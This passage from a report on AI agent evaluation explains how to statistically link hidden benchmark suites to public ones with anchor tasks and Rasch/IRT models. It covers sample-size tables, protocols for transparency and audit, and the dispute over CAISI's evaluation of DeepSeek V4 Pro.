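Guessing the average score for every agent gives errors of 13.9 and 15.5 points, so using a single random task is barely better than using none. The researchers improved the early predictions by having a language model summarise how each agent worked, then comparing the new agent with others that worked similarly. With one random task on SWE-bench Verified, this lowered the error from 12.7 to 8.1 points. With 20 tasks, the error fell only from 4.8 to 4.3 points.

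Krumdick and colleagues came closer to the custodian's problem by predicting results on 112 tasks that a model had not attempted. After 16 adaptively chosen questions, the average error was below 7 percentage points. After 128 questions it was still between 5 and 6 points, so most of the remaining error did not come from asking too few questions.

The link came from 55 other models, which had answered all the questions in every benchmark in the same testing software. The 16 anchor questions only place one more model on the resulting scale. Once a custodian has paid for such a link, it can expect to save a great deal on testing each new agent. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

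### Small and clustered sets of agents

Agents are scarcer than tasks, whereas standard IRT software is designed for many test-takers and few questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the estimates. They simulated results under three IRT models, using task properties and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks, and compared four fitting methods across 18,000 conditions. Classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and estimates of task properties when there were few language models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

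Most agent suites are small enough for the classical methods, but no method can make up for uninformative data. Suppose 15 agents have abilities near −2 and another 15 near 2, with none between. A task with difficulty 0 is too hard for one group and too easy for the other, so each attempt provides only about 0.1 units of information. One extra failure raises the estimated difficulty by roughly 0.3 logits, compared with 0.13 if all 30 agents had abilities near 0. A custodian that tests a few old open-weight models and a few leading commercial ones could easily end up with such a gap in abilities.

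Discrimination is even harder to estimate than difficulty. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted a 2PL to results from safety benchmarks, picked the 25 questions with the highest discriminations, and checked those values across random splits of the data. On two benchmarks, the questions kept only 28% and 38% of their original discrimination, because much of it was due to chance. Using priors that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

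The full collection behind *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers 192 language models, several times as many as CAISI's 35. A custodian with a dozen agents therefore has no good way to tell which anchors discriminate best, and should not choose anchors on that basis. *Growing Pains* also found that the most discriminating anchors were bunched in a narrow range of ability, which is another reason to avoid them.

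### The link between METR's two versions

METR's move from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 gives a real example of a link with very few agents. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the two versions using seven AI systems that METR had measured on both. He fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their time horizons:

log₂(new horizon) = intercept + slope × log₂(old horizon)

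A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so a single shift on the logarithmic scale would link the two versions. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, so the result doesn't depend on any single system.

The difference matters most for systems that are far apart. Two systems whose old horizons differ by a factor of 16 would differ by a factor of about 28 on the new version, with the ends of the interval giving about 17 and 47. A reader who joined old and new results into one series could mistake part of the change in the test for faster progress.

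The line is a diagnostic, not a finished conversion. Ordinary regression treats the old horizons as exact, but they have wide margins of error, and random errors in them tend to flatten the slope. The two versions also share many tasks, so some errors probably affect both measurements of a system.

Costa also calculated that with seven common systems, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take 31 systems, if the noise and the spread of horizons stayed the same.

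He repeated the exercise with six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. After he converted the scores to log-odds, the slope was 0.976, with an interval from 0.793 to 1.159. A slope of 1 would mean a simple shift between the tests, but the study had only about a 6% chance of detecting a departure as small as the one it found, so the result is not evidence that the units are equal. Detecting a 10% difference would take 23 systems. The slope also depends on the scale, and raw percentages gave 1.312.

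The number of systems needed depends on how widely their horizons are spread. A wider spread reduces the error of the slope, so a set with twice the spread could detect a 10% difference with about ten systems instead of 31. Costa recommends choosing common systems deliberately, across the whole range of scores and from different model families. For a custodian, a weak, a middling and a strong agent would be more useful than three of the current leading models.

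### Sibling models

Developers often release several models built from the same base, and other groups adapt open-weight models into dozens of variants. Krumdick and colleagues note that most of the thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard come from a small set of base models. These related models share training data, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If a base model saw the solution to an anchor during training, all its variants may solve that anchor easily, and a calibration that treats them as independent agents will underestimate the uncertainty in its difficulty.

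The correction for clustered tasks also works for clustered agents. Suppose 30 agents come from six families of five, and the residuals of two siblings on the same task correlate at 0.4. The effective number of agents is

30 / (1 + 4 × 0.4) ≈ 11.5

With 20 anchors and the same loss of information in both calibrations, the linking error rises from 0.16 to about 0.22 logits. If the same families took part in both calibrations, some of the error would cancel, because a family's aptitude for an anchor would affect both estimates of that anchor's difficulty.

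The correlation of 0.4 is invented. The small errors for the Mixtral family in Li and colleagues' test suggest that siblings may matter less in practice, at least for short questions. A custodian can check its own link by leaving out one family at a time. A family has too much influence if leaving it out changes the shift much more than leaving out the same number of unrelated agents does.

### How many for which purpose

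The custodian can rank agents that have all taken the hidden suite without using anchors. An error in B shifts all their converted scores by the same amount, so it can't change their order or the distances between them. The custodian needs a link only to compare these agents with others that have taken just the public suite.

For reporting a coarse ability level, 10 to 20 independent anchors and about 30 agents in each calibration are a reasonable minimum. Suppose a custodian reports ability in bands one logit wide, and an agent's true ability is in the middle of a band. If the agent attempts 150 hidden tasks and the link uses 20 anchors, the agent has about a 3% chance of being placed in the wrong band. With 10 anchors, the chance is about 7%. An agent near the edge of a band could be placed on either side of it, however good the link is.

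A threshold decision can need far more anchors when the agent is close to the threshold. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that an agent is above a certain level on the public scale. The table gives the number of independent anchors needed, assuming 30 agents in each calibration, a drift of 0.5 logits and success near 50%.

| Estimated distance above the threshold | Agent attempts 150 hidden tasks | Agent attempts 300 hidden tasks |
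|---|---|---|
| 0.5 logits | 8 | 7 |
| 0.4 logits | 16 | 12 |
| 0.3 logits | 79 | 26 |
| 0.2 logits | No number is enough | 357 |

At 0.3 logits, doubling the number of hidden tasks reduces the number of anchors needed by 53, because uncertainty in the agent's own results accounts for most of the permitted error. At 0.2 logits with 150 tasks, that uncertainty alone exceeds the permitted error, so even a perfect link would not be enough.

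The small numbers in the first row are enough only if the custodian already knows how much its anchors drift. Eight anchors are too few to estimate drift or recognise a faulty anchor, so 20 is a safer minimum even for an agent well above the threshold. If the agent is also far from the anchors' average difficulty, the custodian needs to check the unit too, and Costa's estimate of 23 to 31 common agents applies to that check.

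Finding 30 agents that are different enough, and 52 anchors that newer models have not seen, is likely to be harder than paying for the runs. In the data that Ndzomga used, a SWE-bench Verified task cost a median of $3.26 to run, although the most expensive model cost $32 per task. At the median price, running 52 anchors on 30 agents costs about $5,000.

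## What outsiders can check

The custodian of a hidden suite usually chooses the anchors, runs the agents and computes the link. If it publishes only the converted scores, outsiders can't tell a careful link from a careless or self-serving one.

The choice of anchors alone can greatly change the result. Suppose a custodian has 30 candidate anchors, and the differences between their public and hidden difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.72 logits, as in the earlier drift estimate. If the custodian drops the ten anchors with the smallest differences, the shift B rises by about 0.4 logits, or roughly 70 points on CAISI's scale. Every agent tested on the hidden suite then looks stronger by that amount relative to agents with only public results. An honest custodian could make the same error by discarding "drifted" anchors until the scores looked plausible.

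### Evidence a custodian can publish

If the anchors come from a public suite, a custodian can publish all of the following without revealing a hidden task:

| Published item | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|
| List of anchors, dated before the runs | Choosing anchors after seeing the results |
| Each agent's result on each anchor | A badly configured agent, or a mistake in the calibration |
| A and B, with their standard errors | A wrong conversion, or a claim of too much precision |
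| Each anchor's residual, or distance from the linking line | An anchor that drifted by itself |
| B recalculated without each anchor in turn | A link that depends on one anchor |
| Raw hidden scores beside the linked ones | A mistake in converting an agent's score |

In the earlier example with one exposed anchor, B was 0.8. Dropping the exposed anchor lowers it to about 0.53, while dropping any one of the others raises it to between 0.85 and 0.90. A reader who saw those five numbers would know which anchor to investigate.

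The custodian should publish its rule for dropping anchors along with the dated list of anchors, because the list is of little use if the custodian can later drop any it likes.

The custodian could also publish the full table of hidden results, with numbers in place of task names. Outsiders could then refit the Rasch model, and if the custodian labelled tasks from the same repository with the same letter, they could test for dependence between those tasks. A developer would learn that its agent failed task 37 but not what task 37 was. However, a company that hosts the model might be able to identify the tasks by matching the table to its own records of the runs.

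### Errors that published results can't reveal

Drift shared by all the anchors does not show up in any of these items. In the earlier example, this drift added 1.5 logits to B, but leaving out any one anchor would have changed B by less than 0.03.

Flawed hidden tasks are just as hard to see from outside. Suppose 15 of 150 hidden tasks reject one agent's correct solutions because it saves its output in an unexpected format, so it passes 54% of the suite instead of 60%. If the tasks are about equally hard, this lowers its estimated ability by a quarter of a logit, or about 43 points on CAISI's scale. The anchor results wouldn't reveal the problem. A reader with the full table of hidden results would see the agent failing tasks that weaker agents pass, but couldn't tell whether the agent or the scoring was at fault.

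Outsiders also can't see runs that the custodian doesn't report. The custodian might test one agent three times and publish only the best result, or fix a crash for one developer's agent but count the same crash as a failure for another's.

### A protocol for linking

A custodian can prevent some of these errors by making its main decisions before it has any results:

1. Choose at least 20 public anchors that match the hidden suite's content and come from many repositories, and check their tests for faults. Publish the list, the rule for dropping anchors, and a digital fingerprint of each hidden task. (A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.)
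2. Fix the scaffold, tools, budgets, number of attempts and rule on cheating, and use the same settings for anchors and hidden tasks.
3. Assemble about 36 agents from many developers, ranging from weak to strong. Include some whose training ended before the anchors' solutions appeared. Set six agents aside at random.
4. Run the other 30 on the anchors and the hidden suite, and fit a Rasch model to their results, separately from the public calibration.
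5. Test for drift, first by comparing the anchors with one another and then by computing B separately for older and newer agents. Apply the published rule to one anchor at a time.
6. Compute the link, and estimate its error by resampling whole repositories.
7. Use the link to predict the public scores of the six agents set aside, then compare the predictions with their actual scores.
8. Publish the results, including any failed checks.
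9. Repeat the process on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, and announce changes to the anchors or settings before each round.

The test in step 7 needs several agents because one agent's score is weak evidence about the link. Suppose an agent's result on 150 hidden tasks predicts a score of 70% on 100 public tasks that were not anchors. With a linking error of 0.16 logits, an actual score anywhere from about 57% to 83% would be consistent with a sound link. If the predictions for six agents are off by more than about 8 points on average, all in the same direction, chance is an unlikely explanation.

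This test can detect when linked suites need different abilities, but it can miss a leak of the whole public suite. Comparing older and newer agents, as in step 5, protects better against such a leak.

### What testing standards ask for

The main guidance for testing programmes in the United States is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three professional associations. According to *Validity*, a chapter of the technical report from the school-testing consortium Smarter Balanced, the Standards make validation the "joint responsibility" of a test's developer and its users. People who use scores from a hidden test suite can't do their part unless its custodian gives them something to examine.

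The Standards also cover norms, which are a reference group's results used to interpret other scores. The course slides *Norms and Standardized Scores* quote Standard 5.9, under which researchers should precisely describe the population and report how they sampled it, participation rates, any weighting, the dates of testing and descriptive statistics. A custodian's reference group is its panel of agents, so the custodian should report which agents it tested and when, how it chose them, and which ones it tried to include but couldn't.

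Moses considers it essential to document how a programme produces and maintains its scores and how those scores relate to other programmes' scores. The testing standards of NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, require evidence and theory to support every proposed use of an equated score. By that rule, evidence that a linked score ranks agents correctly doesn't justify using the score as a safety threshold.

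Guidance on AI evaluation is less settled. NIST is the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft, describes consistent practices for transparency and reproducibility as only beginning to emerge. NIST's more specific document on statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two things that a score might measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in that set.

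The difference affects the margin of error. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of 150 tasks, half of all attempts succeed, and its chance of success varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. The standard error is about 1.5 points for its performance on those 150 tasks but 3.2 points for tasks of that kind. A custodian that claims its hidden score predicts performance on other tasks needs the larger figure.

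NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the document, recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they mean, adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. The examples use 22 language models on three sets of questions, so they don't test the advice on agent tasks. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation follows this advice only in part, because it names a statistical model but doesn't explain its margins of error.

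### Checks by a second party

Another institute could rerun the anchors without seeing any hidden tasks. Running 20 anchors on five agents takes 100 attempts, which would cost about $330 at the median price in Ndzomga's data. If the agents passed 60% of attempts in the custodian's run and 75% in the second institute's, the difference would be a little over twice its standard error, and the two should compare their settings. A rerun can detect that an agent was badly configured or that the best of several runs was reported without saying so, but not that a hidden task is faulty.

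The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) published guidance in July on designing, running and debugging automated evaluations. Its members would be natural partners for rerunning anchor tasks, but no institute appears to have published a rerun of another's.

An auditor with access to the hidden suite can check much more, including the scoring code, the logs of unreported runs, and whether the anchors resemble the hidden tasks. WestEd's *Framework for Collecting Evidence for Test Validation* (2020) evaluates judgements about content by whether the experts are credible, their method is described and their findings are explained. An auditor can publish the experts' credentials, their method and an explanation of their findings without publishing the tasks.

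Florida's legislature commissioned an audit of this kind for the state's school exams in 2015. The governor and the leaders of the two legislative chambers each named one member of the panel that selected the auditing company. Wiley, Hembry and colleagues (2015) carried out the audit, and the Florida Department of Education (2015) reported that they found the scaling, equating and scoring generally consistent with the Standards. But the state's largest teachers' union objected that the auditors had finished in less than 90 days and had longstanding ties to the company that ran the test, according to Sunshine State News. Three weeks after the state released the audit, people still disagreed over how well the exams suited Florida's pupils (Ujifusa, 2015). The audit gave the public expert evidence it could not have gathered itself, but people who distrusted the auditors had little reason to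 accept their verdict. A custodian should therefore let someone else choose its auditor.

Another arrangement is for one group to write the tasks and another to run models on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST announced such a programme in July 2026. Outside researchers contribute test data that model developers can't see, and NIST runs leading models on it. The researchers know their tasks well enough to question a strange result, and NIST has less reason to defend tasks it didn't write.

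When a custodian retires hidden tasks and releases them, anyone can inspect those tasks as an auditor would and compare them with the fingerprints from step 1 to confirm that nobody has changed them. The custodian should pick the tasks at random, because otherwise it could release only the good ones. Even then, if outsiders check 30 of 150 tasks and find no flaws, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 13 of the 150 were flawed. These checks also happen only after people have used the scores.

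### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro led to an argument about this kind of trust. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own figures showed the model performing as well as American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's evaluation placed it about eight months behind.

On the forum Hacker News, a user called ollin pointed out that two of the largest gaps between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which are internal CAISI benchmarks. The user took this to mean that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks, but added that a less charitable reading was that the US government had found US models to be best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". The user also warned that an evaluator can tilt the results by overlooking more bugs in its tests of some models than of others, and that an evaluation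 led by China might reach the opposite conclusion.

The scores only partly fit the less charitable reading. GPT-5.5 leads by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 34 on PortBench, but it also leads by 33 on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to ARC Prize. Its lead on each of the other six benchmarks is at most 7 points. CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond from challenges on a university's security platform and doesn't list it as held out, so the benchmark may be less private than the comment assumed. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, does no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on either benchmark CAISI built. A general bias towards American models would not produce that result, but a bias towards the leading ones could.

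CAISI states in its evaluation that it "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and did not select benchmarks based on results. If so, DeepSeek's poor performance on PortBench was not the reason CAISI chose it. But the evaluation gives no date for the commitment and doesn't point to an earlier copy of the list. For five of the nine benchmarks, CAISI cites descriptions in an earlier evaluation, so outsiders can see that those were not new choices. It cites no earlier descriptions for the other four, which include all three benchmarks with large gaps.

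Committing to a suite also leaves many later decisions open, such as how to weight the benchmarks and handle partial credit. One of CAISI's charts, according to its caption, shows benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro lags behind US models. CAISI therefore chose that chart's benchmarks by their results, even if it fixed the full suite in advance. Its main table does list all nine benchmarks.

Neither the objection nor the commitment shows whether PortBench's tasks and scoring are sound. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, to rule out errors in how it ran the model. That check doesn't cover the scaffold the model used on PortBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified with the same scaffold, so a general failure to use tools is unlikely, but a fault specific to PortBench would not affect that score.

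PortBench may also affect the eight-month estimate less than the argument implies. If the nine benchmarks in the main table had received all the weight, PortBench would have counted for a tenth of the total, and CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 for a fifth each. The fit used 16 benchmarks, so the true shares could be smaller. CAISI could settle this by publishing DeepSeek's estimated ability with each benchmark left out in turn.

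DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights are public, so a second institute could test it on PortBench without sending the tasks to DeepSeek. ARC Prize could do the same with its semi-private set. An evaluation led by China on its own hidden suite would raise the same doubts in reverse, unless both institutes also ran the same public anchors on the same models and published every result. If their anchor results agreed, any disagreement on the hidden suites would have to come from the tasks or how each institute ran them. If the anchor results differed, the institutes would need to compare their settings before arguing about the models.
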